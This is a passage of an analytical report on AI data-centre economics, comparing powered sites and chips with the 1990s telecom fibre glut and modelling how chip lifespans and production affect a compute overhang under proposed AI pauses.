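Power contracts can last much longer than a tenant's need for electricity, but they don't always oblige the tenant to buy any. Meta has agreements of three to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy, with no minimum volume. If Meta needs less, the generating companies have to find other buyers.

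The risk is harder to pass on when a utility builds a power plant mainly for one customer. Entergy, a New Orleans-based utility, is developing a gas plant next to Hyperion. Such plants usually run for decades, but Meta can leave its buildings after four years. If Meta left and no one replaced it, Entergy or its other customers could have to pay for much of the plant, depending on how long Meta's separate electricity contract ran.

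### Why chips move to the site

An owner can move chips to another site, but not a grid connection. A working site with power is therefore likely to get new chips or a new owner when its first business fails, much as later companies reused the fibre routes of bankrupt telecom firms.

xAI's first Colossus site shows how this can happen without a failure. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so Colossus soon lost its lead, but Anthropic then rented the whole site.

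A ready site is valuable largely because it saves time. Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and past projects have taken as long as six. At the highest five-year contract prices described earlier, a Blackwell chip earns about $1.00 per kilowatt-hour after running and purchase costs. Having a megawatt available two years sooner would then be worth about $17 million, more than it costs to build the data centre around it. At the lowest of those prices, the chip earns nothing after costs, so having power sooner adds no value.

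Better chips also make a fixed power supply more useful. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia advertises about ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from Grace Blackwell. That is a seller's figure, and the gain will vary between models. Revenue will also rise less than tenfold if token prices keep falling. But even a much smaller gain gives an owner a strong reason to refit a powered site rather than abandon it.

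A new owner can often run a site profitably when the old one couldn't. If it buys a $1 billion building for $400 million, it needs much less rent to earn the same return, and it can spend some of the saving on liquid cooling. The first investors lose money, but the computing power stays at the same site under the new owner. Old chips may go abroad, but their replacements go into the same hall, so the location of computing power is more stable than the location of any particular chip. Computing power is also fairly concentrated, since the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

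### The most exposed sites

Expensive electricity matters most when chip rents are low. With power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run. At 20 cents it costs about $0.50. An owner could ignore the difference when A100s rented for $1.35 an hour, but at a rent of $0.45 the chip would be worth running only at the cheaper site. In a slump, owners would switch off old chips first at sites with expensive power. Those sites would also have more trouble attracting new chips if cheaper sites had room.

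Inefficient cooling leaves less electricity for the chips. Cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's power, according to Parker. On a 100-megawatt connection, cooling that takes 40% leaves at most 60 megawatts for computing, while cooling that takes 10% leaves up to 90. Climate also affects how much power cooling needs. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need additional cooling equipment only in the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Systems that accept coolant at 45°C narrow the gap, because outdoor air can cool it to that temperature even on fairly warm days. Air-cooled halls in hot climates are the worst placed, particularly if they lack the space or water pipes to convert to liquid cooling.

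The tenant's finances matter as much as the equipment. An owner that uses its own building can switch it to other work, and Hyperion's investors have a guarantee from a very profitable company. A landlord whose only tenant is a heavily indebted neocloud may have neither protection. The neocloud's lenders may keep its chips running in the building for a while, but they have no reason to leave them there if they can move them somewhere cheaper.

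Some projects generate all or part of their electricity on site, so they can open without waiting for a full grid connection. They make up fewer than 10% of the projects Currence tracks but nearly half of the announced capacity. If the tenant leaves a site with no grid connection, the owner can't sell the electricity to anyone else, and the generators may be worth more at another site.

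## The telecom overbuild of 1996 to 2002 and what became of the fibre

Telecom companies in the late 1990s built far more long-distance fibre than they could sell, and dozens went bankrupt. The fibre stayed in the ground, and some of it was still carrying traffic 25 years later. Powered data-centre sites could outlast their first owners in the same way. AI chips are a poorer match because they are more like the equipment at the ends of a fibre than the fibre itself.

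### Why carriers built so much

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. To build a long-distance route, a carrier first obtains a right of way, usually along a road, railway or pipeline. It buries ducts there and pulls a cable of many fibres through them. It then "lights" a fibre by attaching lasers and switches at the ends. Fibre without this equipment is called dark fibre.

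The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition just as the web was bringing millions of people online. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They trace the boom to changes in technology and regulation, and say that market forecasts became very uncertain during these changes and turned out to be very wrong.

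The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce published this claim in April 1998, using data that ended in 1996. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), a trade association traced it to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks.

Traffic really had grown that fast for a short time. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that it rose about 90-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996. In the years before and after, it roughly doubled annually. Six years of doubling every three months would have multiplied traffic by 17 million. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, points out in *Internet growth* that this would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second for every internet user, day and night, when most people had modems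 that could send at most 28,000. Yet in late 2000 the head of Level 3, a large new carrier, was still citing the claim to financial analysts as proof that fibre would remain scarce.

Carriers also applied this growth rate to their whole networks, although the internet used only a tenth of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. The table projects four years of growth from the shares and growth rates in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002).

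| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand comes to four times its 1997 level, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth by the end of 2001. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown nearly 2,500-fold.

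Over the same four years, the potential capacity of US long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold, 125 times as much as demand. A carrier that believed the false growth rate would still have expected a shortage.

### How fibre already in the ground gained capacity

Most of the 500-fold increase in capacity came from better equipment, which raised the amount each fibre could carry about a hundredfold. Carriers increased the length of fibre in their long-distance cables only about fivefold.

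Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying its own stream of data. Amplifiers along the route strengthen all the colours together, and equipment at the far end separates them. A carrier can start with one or two colours and add more by plugging in new cards. By 2002 the best systems could send 80 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, or 800 gigabits per second through one fibre. Odlyzko put average traffic on all US internet backbones at about 300 gigabits per second. The comparison shows how little fibre the country needed, although no single fibre could have replaced the backbones, since the traffic went to different places and had busy hours.

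Even if carriers had laid no new fibre after 1997, potential capacity could still have grown 25 times as much as demand. This assumes that old fibre could take the new equipment, which was not always true. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) cites a planner at OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, who said that fibre which needed correction to carry 10 gigabits per second on each colour of light would probably be useless at 40.

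Some of the spare fibre was a sensible purchase. Most of the cost of a route lies in the right of way and the digging, so carriers saved money by burying cables with as many as 432 fibres, along with empty ducts, instead of digging again later. A low share of lit fibre doesn't by itself show that a carrier made a mistake.

### How many of the networks were new

Many companies laid fibre along the same routes. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that they dug up the streets of Washington, D.C., so often that the mayor suspended trenching. The consultant Richard Thayer recalled that each company was "laying fiber next to what was put there last month".

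However, much of the apparent growth came from companies sharing fibre. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, used company filings and press releases to separate the routes each carrier owned from those it leased or swapped. The national networks' total length rose from 104,000 route miles in 1996 to 396,000 in 2001, but carriers owned only 38% of the added miles. For the rest, they had rights to use another company's fibre or duct space, typically for 20 years. By 2001 there were 19 national networks, some of which owned no routes.

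Hogendorn concludes that only the sharing of fibre was excessive. Leases and swaps put many more sellers on the same routes, and competition among them drove prices down. In 2001 the industry was as competitive as one with 15 companies of equal size if shared miles are included, but only as competitive as one with eight if they are not.

This explains the price war better than it explains the unused fibre. A route mile counts the same whether its cable holds 12 fibres or 432. Carriers built too much as well as sharing too much, since the route miles they owned more than doubled between 1996 and 2001, while the inflation-adjusted revenue of the whole US telecom industry rose by 27%.

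### How large the glut was

Published estimates of the share of fibre in use ranged from about 1% to 35%, largely because analysts measured different things. The undersea shares below are capacity in service divided by potential capacity.

| What the figure measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US fibre that carriers had lit, 2001 | 35% | Merrill Lynch, via Hardy |
| Average traffic as a share of active US capacity, 2002 | 10.7% | Merrill Lynch, via Hardy |
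| Potential capacity into Chicago that carriers had lit | 1.3% | TeleGeography, via Laser Focus World |
| The same for Europe | 1.8% | TeleGeography, via Laser Focus World |
| The same for transatlantic cables | 22% | TeleGeography, via Laser Focus World |
| The same for cables within Asia | 4% | TeleGeography, via Laser Focus World |

Active equipment ran at 10.7% of capacity, about 70% of the historical average, which Merrill Lynch put at 15%. That average is low because networks need spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns. The huge surplus was in dark fibre and unused wavelengths, for which carriers had not yet bought the equipment needed at each end.

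OFS Fitel used the same 10.7% to predict a shortage by the winter of 2002. It assumed peak traffic was ten times the average, which would require 107% of the available capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were five or six times the average, which would require 54% to 64%. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association warned that some callers would not get a dial tone. The predicted shortage did not occur. OFS Fitel had fibre to sell, and the association represented equipment makers.

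Prices were a clearer sign of the glut. Mark (2002) reports in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* that prices between major American and European cities fell by about 70% in each of the three years to 2002. At that rate, capacity that cost $100 at the start would have cost about $2.70 by the end. TeleGeography, the research firm behind the figures, thought the glut was unlikely to push prices lower because they were already at or below cost. Its research director later told Wired that "carriers keep finding ways of redefining cost".

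More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never filed for bankruptcy, so Hogendorn's claim that almost all of the 19 national networks were in bankruptcy in 2002 is too strong. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites Odlyzko's estimate that $150 billion was wasted on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

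US internet traffic grew by 85% in 2002, and Odlyzko notes in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecom services was still rising. Long-distance carriers suffered because prices fell faster than traffic grew. A carrier that doubled its traffic while its price fell by 70% would lose 40% of its revenue.

### Global Crossing

Gary Winnick founded Global Crossing in 1997. Groups of established telephone companies had paid for earlier undersea cables, but Global Crossing raised private money for its first, Atlantic Crossing-1, and sold capacity to newcomers for less. The company assumed that traffic would double every year, which was about right, but it misjudged the competition. Other companies laid cables too, and as prices fell, customers took short leases instead of buying 20-year rights, according to Lightwave's *World shrinks for struggling Global Crossing*.

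Global Crossing spent nearly $15 billion in five years on a network that reached 27 countries, CBS News reported. In mid-2001 its chief executive, Tom Casey, said in a press release that the business plan was "fully funded" and that sales contracts had already recovered more than half of the construction cost. The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion.

Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, offered $750 million for 79% of the reorganised Global Crossing. Creditors refused, and the company held an auction hoping for a better price, according to the Taipei Times (2002). Palazzo, in *“Monster” Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital*, gave the asking price as $1.4 billion. The auction drew only three credible bids. CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reported that the same two companies agreed in August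 to pay $250 million, and that a financial adviser testified that the continuing collapse of the business had frightened bidders.

The January offer valued all the shares at about $950 million. The August deal was for 61.5% of the shares and valued all of them at $407 million, so creditors lost more than half of the value by refusing the first offer. Converge Digest's *Global Crossing Emerges From Chapter 11* (2003) reports that Singapore Technologies Telemedia also bought $200 million of the new company's notes, and that creditors received the cash. The shares and notes together came to about 4% of what the network had cost to build.

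US security officials influenced who could buy Global Crossing. The Defense Department and the FBI feared that Hutchison's possible ties to the Chinese government would compromise the network, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2003). Singapore Technologies Telemedia went ahead alone, buying the entire 61.5% stake under terms that included security commitments, according to documents at the FCC, the US communications regulator. The sale closed in December 2003, almost two years after the bankruptcy filing.

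### What became of the fibre

Global Crossing's cables kept working under a series of owners. Level 3 bought the company in 2011. The FCC (2023) licensed a company to operate Atlantic Crossing-1, 25 years after the cable opened. Colt, a London-based carrier, was buying that company at the time. Colt also owns Atlantic Crossing-2 and has been building American routes to link its undersea network to data centres, according to Colt's *New future-ready US infrastructure to support customers’ global growth plans*.

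A network was more likely to survive bankruptcy if the carrier owned the land under it. Hogendorn compares these carriers with nineteenth-century railways, whose tracks had no other use. An insolvent railway shed its debts and kept running trains, so its rivals faced as much competition as before. A carrier that relied on leases could withdraw more easily. EPIK, which belonged to a Florida railway, shrank from 11,500 route miles in 2000 to 1,244 a year later, and it owned all the miles that remained. The fibre on its former routes stayed with the companies that had leased it out.

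Much of the dark fibre stayed unused for years. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. Odlyzko's later figures suggest it would have taken longer. If capacity was 125 times too large at the end of 2001, demand that doubled every year would have needed seven years to catch up. Communications of the ACM describes a bust that lasted for most of the decade, with little new construction, and says much fibre was still dark afterwards, although nobody knew how much. Some of it probably never carried any traffic, because carriers could pull newer and better fibre through the empty ducts.

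Undersea cables have less room for improvement because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers on the seabed. In 2002 operators switched off TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, after less than 14 years. One colour of light on the newest cables could carry about 18 times as much data as all of TAT-8. Its successor TAT-14 opened in 2001 and closed in 2020, although engineers design such cables to last 25 years. TeleGeography's *Out With the Old Cables, in With the New* explains that TAT-14 had reached the end of its economic life because newer cables carry far more data and cost less to maintain.

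Cheap long-distance capacity made some new services affordable. In 2002 a network paid about $150 a month for each megabit per second of backbone capacity and, in Odlyzko's example, used 30% of it. Sending a film the size of a DVD therefore cost about $7, and a 90% fall in the price of capacity would reduce that to 70 cents. Odlyzko expected people to download files rather than stream video, and wrote that internet costs did not threaten Blockbuster, the video-rental chain. YouTube opened in 2005, Netflix began streaming in 2007, and Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010. The glut was only one reason for the shift to streaming, which also needed faster home connections, and most of the cost of internet service lay at the edges of the network.

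### How AI chips differ from fibre

Unlike buried fibre, which became more valuable as lasers improved, a chip loses value when better chips arrive. Software can raise the output of an old chip, but most improvements help new chips as well, so the old one doesn't catch up. The site, with its building and grid connection, is the part of an AI data centre most like fibre, because each new generation of chips can do more computation with the same electricity.

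| | Buried fibre | AI chip | Powered site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | often 20 years or more | 5 to 10 years | 30 years or more |
| Effect of better equipment | it can carry more data | customers may replace it | it can do more computation |
| Power needed | none in the glass, some for lasers and amplifiers | about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100, including its share of the site | set by the grid connection |
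| Can the owner move it? | no | yes | no |

Chips have more in common with the lasers and routers at the ends of the fibre than with the fibre itself. Odlyzko observed in 2002 that the surplus of this equipment was smaller, and that obsolescence made it less severe because carriers would soon want newer models anyway. A surplus of chips would probably also clear faster than the surplus of fibre did, but their owners would recover less. A carrier could leave fibre dark for seven years and then light it with the latest equipment, but a chip stored for that long would perform no better than when it went into storage.

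Chip owners also can't cut prices as far as fibre owners could. The new owner of a bankrupt fibre network could keep selling capacity at a tiny fraction of the original price because the network cost little to run. Running an H100 costs $0.70 an hour, as assumed earlier, so even someone who got one for free would switch it off if its rent stayed below that.

The fibre glut could grow so large because most of the surplus was capacity nobody had yet paid to use. Once a cable was in the ground, each advance in lasers raised its potential capacity, whether or not the carrier bought the new lasers. AI computing power does not grow this way, because factories have to make every chip, and someone has to buy it and find electricity for it. A hundredfold surplus of chips is therefore hard to imagine, although a much smaller surplus could still ruin owners with large debts.

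Disputes about how quickly to write off capacity also go back to the fibre boom. Odlyzko argued that companies should write off the cost of a 25-year contract for undersea capacity over about three years, because a customer whose traffic doubled annually would by then need almost ten times as much. That was sound advice for a fast-growing customer, but the cables stayed in use much longer. Similarly, an AI developer may outgrow its chips in three years while they remain useful to someone else.

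### Idle fibre and busy chips

In 2026 AI chips were much busier than long-distance fibre had been in 2002. Hopper chips were hard to rent in the spring, and even during the November surplus, H100 rental prices were well above the previous year's. Rented chips sometimes sit idle, but there is no evidence that most of the world's AI chips were idle.

AI computing capacity also grew more slowly than fibre capacity had. The potential capacity of US fibre grew almost fivefold a year between 1997 and 2001, while demand grew by about 40% a year. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and demand probably grew at least as fast, since H100 rents rose over much the same period.

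Current scarcity is weak evidence about the years ahead, though. Telecom executives were also predicting shortages shortly before the crash. They relied on a growth rate that nobody had checked, while the evidence that chips are scarce comes largely from prices customers have paid. Fibre investors could have looked at prices too, since bandwidth prices were already falling by about 70% a year while carriers were still building. The closest equivalent warning sign for AI would be a long fall in rents on multi-year contracts, and a few weeks of lower rents in November 2026 do not establish one.

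Buyers of cheap computing power might also find uses that its builders never planned, as streaming companies did with cheap bandwidth. They would have less time, because the chips would age while they experimented. Sites with a power supply could stay useful for longer, but someone would have to pay for new chips.

In an AI bankruptcy, governments would have to watch where the chips went and who used them, as well as who bought them. US officials could demand security commitments from Global Crossing's new owner because the network had to keep operating in the United States. The buyer of a failed neocloud could ship its chips abroad or rent them to customers overseas, so officials would also need export licences and limits on rented access.

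## How replacement rates set the size of a compute overhang

Some AI researchers worry that a compute overhang could build up, much as a lot of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s sat unused for years, and that others would have little time to react once someone put it to use. The size of the overhang depends on how many chips exist, and so on how fast factories make new ones and how fast existing ones fail or are retired. Chip lifespan would matter more if production slowed or stopped, but even then most of the stock would last for years.

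### What people mean by an overhang

In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes asking some friends what the term meant and getting different answers. Stein-Perlman advises people to define the term whenever they use it, or avoid it.

Some people use "compute overhang" to mean idle or underused equipment, a sense that comes from economics. Geng Li (2026), in an article for the Federal Reserve, describes the "capital overhang" that followed overinvestment in new technologies such as canals and railways. No single person seems to have been the first to apply the idea to AI chips.

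Some AI chips are always idle. At the end of 2025, for example, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were waiting to be installed. Fast sales growth keeps the uninstalled share high. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and every chip waits three months before it is installed, 20% of all the computing power ever sold is waiting at any given time. With a six-month wait, the share is 37%.

Other people use "compute overhang" to mean chips that are busy with ordinary work but could switch to running a powerful new AI. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave an early account of this in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a conference in October 2010, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If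 software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the right methods. By the time they succeed, there is enough hardware to run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the later human-level AI came, the more abrupt its effects would be.

*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, making the same point: every year without the right algorithm added to "a massive hardware overhang". *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as large amounts of hardware that people can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

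The world's compute stock is only an upper limit on this kind of overhang. Stein-Perlman argues that forecasters should look at how much hardware a developer uses and how much more it could get, rather than at the global supply. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting every other running chip in the world would have increased its computing power seven- to ninefold, but it would have had to outbid every other customer, and many of the chips would have been too old or too scattered for a large training run. Those chips could still have run copies of a finished model, so old chips add more to this overhang than to the supply of chips for training.

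A developer may not need other people's chips to run many copies of a model. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it can run many copies straight away. A comment on AI Impacts' blog points out that the world could therefore go from having no such model to having many copies almost at once. The comment adds that people now use "overhang" less often for this capacity to run many copies.

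In debates about pausing AI, "overhang" usually means hardware progress that accumulates while training is paused. Stein-Perlman discussed this in *Cruxes for overhang* in September 2023, and Jeffrey Heninger set it out step by step a few months later in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Suppose a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep getting better. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than before, and they may make several years of progress in a short time. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of ability than if there had been no ban. Shulman and Sandberg described the same mechanism, but with a missing discovery, rather than a ban, holding back progress.

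### While sales are growing

The earlier formula for the share of old chips also shows how much lifespans affect the stock. If yearly sales have long grown by a factor of *g* and owners retire every chip at age *L*, the share of all computing power ever sold that is still running is

1 − *g*⁻ᴸ

| Yearly growth factor of sales | Share still running if chips last 3 years | Share still running if they last 6 years | Extra stock from the longer life |
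|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 94% | 99.6% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 91% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 67% | 58% |

At the recent growth factor of 2.5, doubling the life of every chip would add 6% to the compute stock. The industry adds that much in about 25 days. Lifespans make little difference because half of all the computing power ever sold would be less than about nine months old. A slightly lower growth factor barely changes the result. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which would put the shares at 92% and 99%.

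If annual sales leveled off, the stock would settle at one year's sales multiplied by the life of a chip in years. Doubling the life of chips would then double the stock.

Newer chips outnumbered the Ampere generation without replacing it, as had happened with the Volta generation. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere's share of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips fell from 87% in late 2022 to 21% in late 2024, while the total computing power of the Ampere chips still in use rose by about a tenth.

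Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. They are answering the objection that officials needn't look for existing chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. The Ampere figures support their answer, since a secret data centre full of A100s would have been just as capable in 2024 as in 2022.

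### After production stops

Now suppose that factories stop making AI chips altogether, and that owners still retire every chip at age *L*. After *t* years, the share of the original stock that is still running is

(1 − *g*⁻⁽ᴸ⁻ᵗ⁾) / (1 − *g*⁻ᴸ)

With *g* at 2.5 and a six-year life, 94% of the stock remains after three years, 60% after five and none after six. Most chips were nearly new when production stopped, so most reach retirement age in the last two years.

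That sudden end is a flaw in the model. With no new chips to buy, owners would keep almost everything that still worked, so only failures would shrink the stock. If a fraction *f* of working chips fails each year, (1 − *f*)ᵗ of the stock is left after *t* years, however old the chips were when production stopped.

The table compares the model with failure rates of 1% a year, a little above the best replacement records, and 9%, the figure people often derive from Meta's Llama 3 training run.

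| Years since production stopped | All chips retire at 3 years | All chips retire at 6 years | 1% fail each year | 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| 3 | 0 | 94% | 97% | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 95% | 62% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 94% | 57% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 39% |

Even at the higher failure rate, it would take a long time to undo the growth of recent years. If the world stopped making chips in mid-2026, with about 31 million H100-equivalents, it would still have about 12 million in mid-2036, roughly the total that designers had sold by mid-2025.

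The figures for ten years are the least certain. Nobody has run a large fleet of modern accelerators for that long, and failures may become more frequent as parts wear out. If a halt also stopped the supply of fans, power supplies and network cards, whole servers would go out of service sooner, though owners could strip broken servers for parts. Scarcity would also give owners more reason to repair chips, cool them well and run them gently.

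If chip production stopped, the number of chips in use would rise at first, because owners would keep installing chips they had already bought. Had production stopped at the end of 2025, installing this backlog would have increased running capacity by between 25% and 67%. A government that wanted to freeze computing power at its current level would therefore have to stop installations as well as production.

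Chips wear out too slowly to eliminate a country's stockpile within a few years. Waiting for them to fail would take longer than most proposed pauses, so someone would have to remove them deliberately. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use under monitoring, but they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could quickly use its chips to work on superintelligence. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

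### Waiting periods

Most proposals to slow AI are much milder than a halt in chip production. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to slow AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day version and delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

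A compute stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about 4% in 14 days, 16% in 60 and 25% in 90. The rule would cover only one use of one new model, so developers could use the added chips to go on training other models and doing research with their older models. A waiting period therefore creates hardly any idle capacity.

A waiting period postpones more capable AI, but the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind. The stock of chips would grow by 37% in 126 days, so a superintelligence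 delayed that long could run on that much more hardware.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits fall well short of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar estimates for the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so Lifland's do not independently confirm Gould and Bostock's. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

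Delaying a training run achieved much less. In Lifland's modelling, postponing a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is probably so short partly because the later run would benefit from six more weeks of research. At current growth, the world would also have 11% more computing power by then. If so, this is a small pause overhang, though a modelled rather than an observed one.

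### Pauses on training compared with halts in production

A long ban on training could create a far larger overhang if factories kept making chips. The table shows the compute stock after five years as a multiple of its initial size. The first two rows omit failures, which would make little difference there.

| What happens during the five years | Stock at the end |
|---|---|
| Large training runs stop, chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 98 times |
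| Large training runs stop, yearly sales stay at the level of the year before | 4 times |
| Chip production also stops, 1% of chips fail each year | 0.95 times |
| Chip production also stops, 9% of chips fail each year | 0.62 times |

A 98-fold increase is not realistic. It would turn 31 million H100-equivalents into about 3 billion. At the efficiency of Nvidia's B200, these would need some 2,600 gigawatts, well over half of the electricity the world uses today. More efficient chips would need less, but growth would still have to slow long before the stock got that large. Even if sales stayed flat, which is a more cautious assumption, the stock would quadruple.

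Demand for chips might also fall during a ban, because developers buy many of them to train new models. But customers would still want to run existing models, and much of the extra demand that raised H100 rental prices in 2026 was for inference. A ban on training alone might therefore slow chip sales much less than its supporters expect.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose limits built into chips that would block training runs above a certain size, and production quotas that would restrict how many chips factories make. They argue that a pause would need technical limits, tracking of chips and legal controls on supply all at once. A further reason to control production is that the longer a ban on training lasts while factories keep working, the more hardware will be available when it ends.

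A quota could let factories replace the chips that fail and still keep the stock at 31 million H100-equivalents. This would allow about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year at a 1% failure rate and 2.8 million at 9%. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. Regulators would need a good estimate of the failure rate, because a quota based on 9% would let the stock grow by 8% in the first year if only 1% of chips failed. They would also have to count computing power instead of chips, or owners could replace each failed A100 with a chip many times as fast.

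Stopping chip production is much more disruptive than pausing training. It would hold back every other use of AI chips, including scientific and medical ones, and chip makers would lose staff and skills that they couldn't recover quickly. These losses would prolong the effects of a halt. Once a ban on training ended, developers could start a large run as soon as they had assembled a cluster, but after years without production, chip makers would first have to rebuild factories and supply chains.

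### Whether other technologies show an overhang

Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies to see whether a pause in AI would be likely to end in a surge. The search covered several hundred graphs of technical progress from 21 case studies by AI Impacts and a database with 135 entries. No technology fully matched the pattern Heninger was looking for, which was a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend as people took advantage of better components.

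The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years. The record still did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress then stopped again. Few people were trying to break the record, and with more money someone might have built a jet car sooner.

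The graph for optical fibre looks more like an overhang, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because one generation of fibre systems needed three improvements at once to work. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what would happen after a government ban.

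Heninger also considered US Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger could not find data on production costs to check this directly.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return when it ends. And it reduces demand for the technology's components, so they improve more slowly too. This last reason applies strongly to AI chips, because AI developers and their customers buy nearly all of them. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving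 whether or not anyone used them to race cars.

One reply on AI Impacts' blog argued that AI could still differ from most technologies, which advance through research on the technology itself, so that a pause in research leaves little to catch up on. If computing power is what limits AI, and it keeps getting cheaper during a pause, developers could catch up quickly afterwards by spending more on it. This is a fair point about a ban on training, but it does not apply to a halt in chip production.

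Other readers proposed the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 as a missing example. The treaties restricted battleships while aircraft and engines kept improving. When the limits lapsed and war came, the United States expanded its navy very quickly, and aircraft carriers turned out to be more important than battleships. One set of figures shows total US tonnage growing almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but it contains large errors, some as large as a factor of ten. The figures suggest a surge in the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the fleets of the other great powers. The United States would also have built a huge fleet for a war with Japan even without the treaties. A navy's size depends mainly on how much a government wants to spend on it, so the case is weak evidence about AI.

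Readers and Heninger also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. The cost of building reactors in the United States fell in the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Heninger notes that supporters of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut costs by perhaps a factor of ten, not the factor of a million that the old trend would imply. One reader answered that better reactor designs have accumulated and some catching up would follow, but slowly, because the industry has lost workers and factories. After a long halt in chip production, some catching up would probably also follow, but slowly, for the same reason.

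Heninger concludes that a pause in AI could produce an overhang, but that nobody should treat this as the most likely result. That seems right for a long ban that drives investors away. But the evidence from other technologies is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because Heninger does not say how many of the graphs include a pause with an outside cause. If only a few do, the search mostly shows that such pauses are rare. It provides little evidence about a short ban during which companies keep buying chips to run existing models.

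### Better algorithms on the same chips

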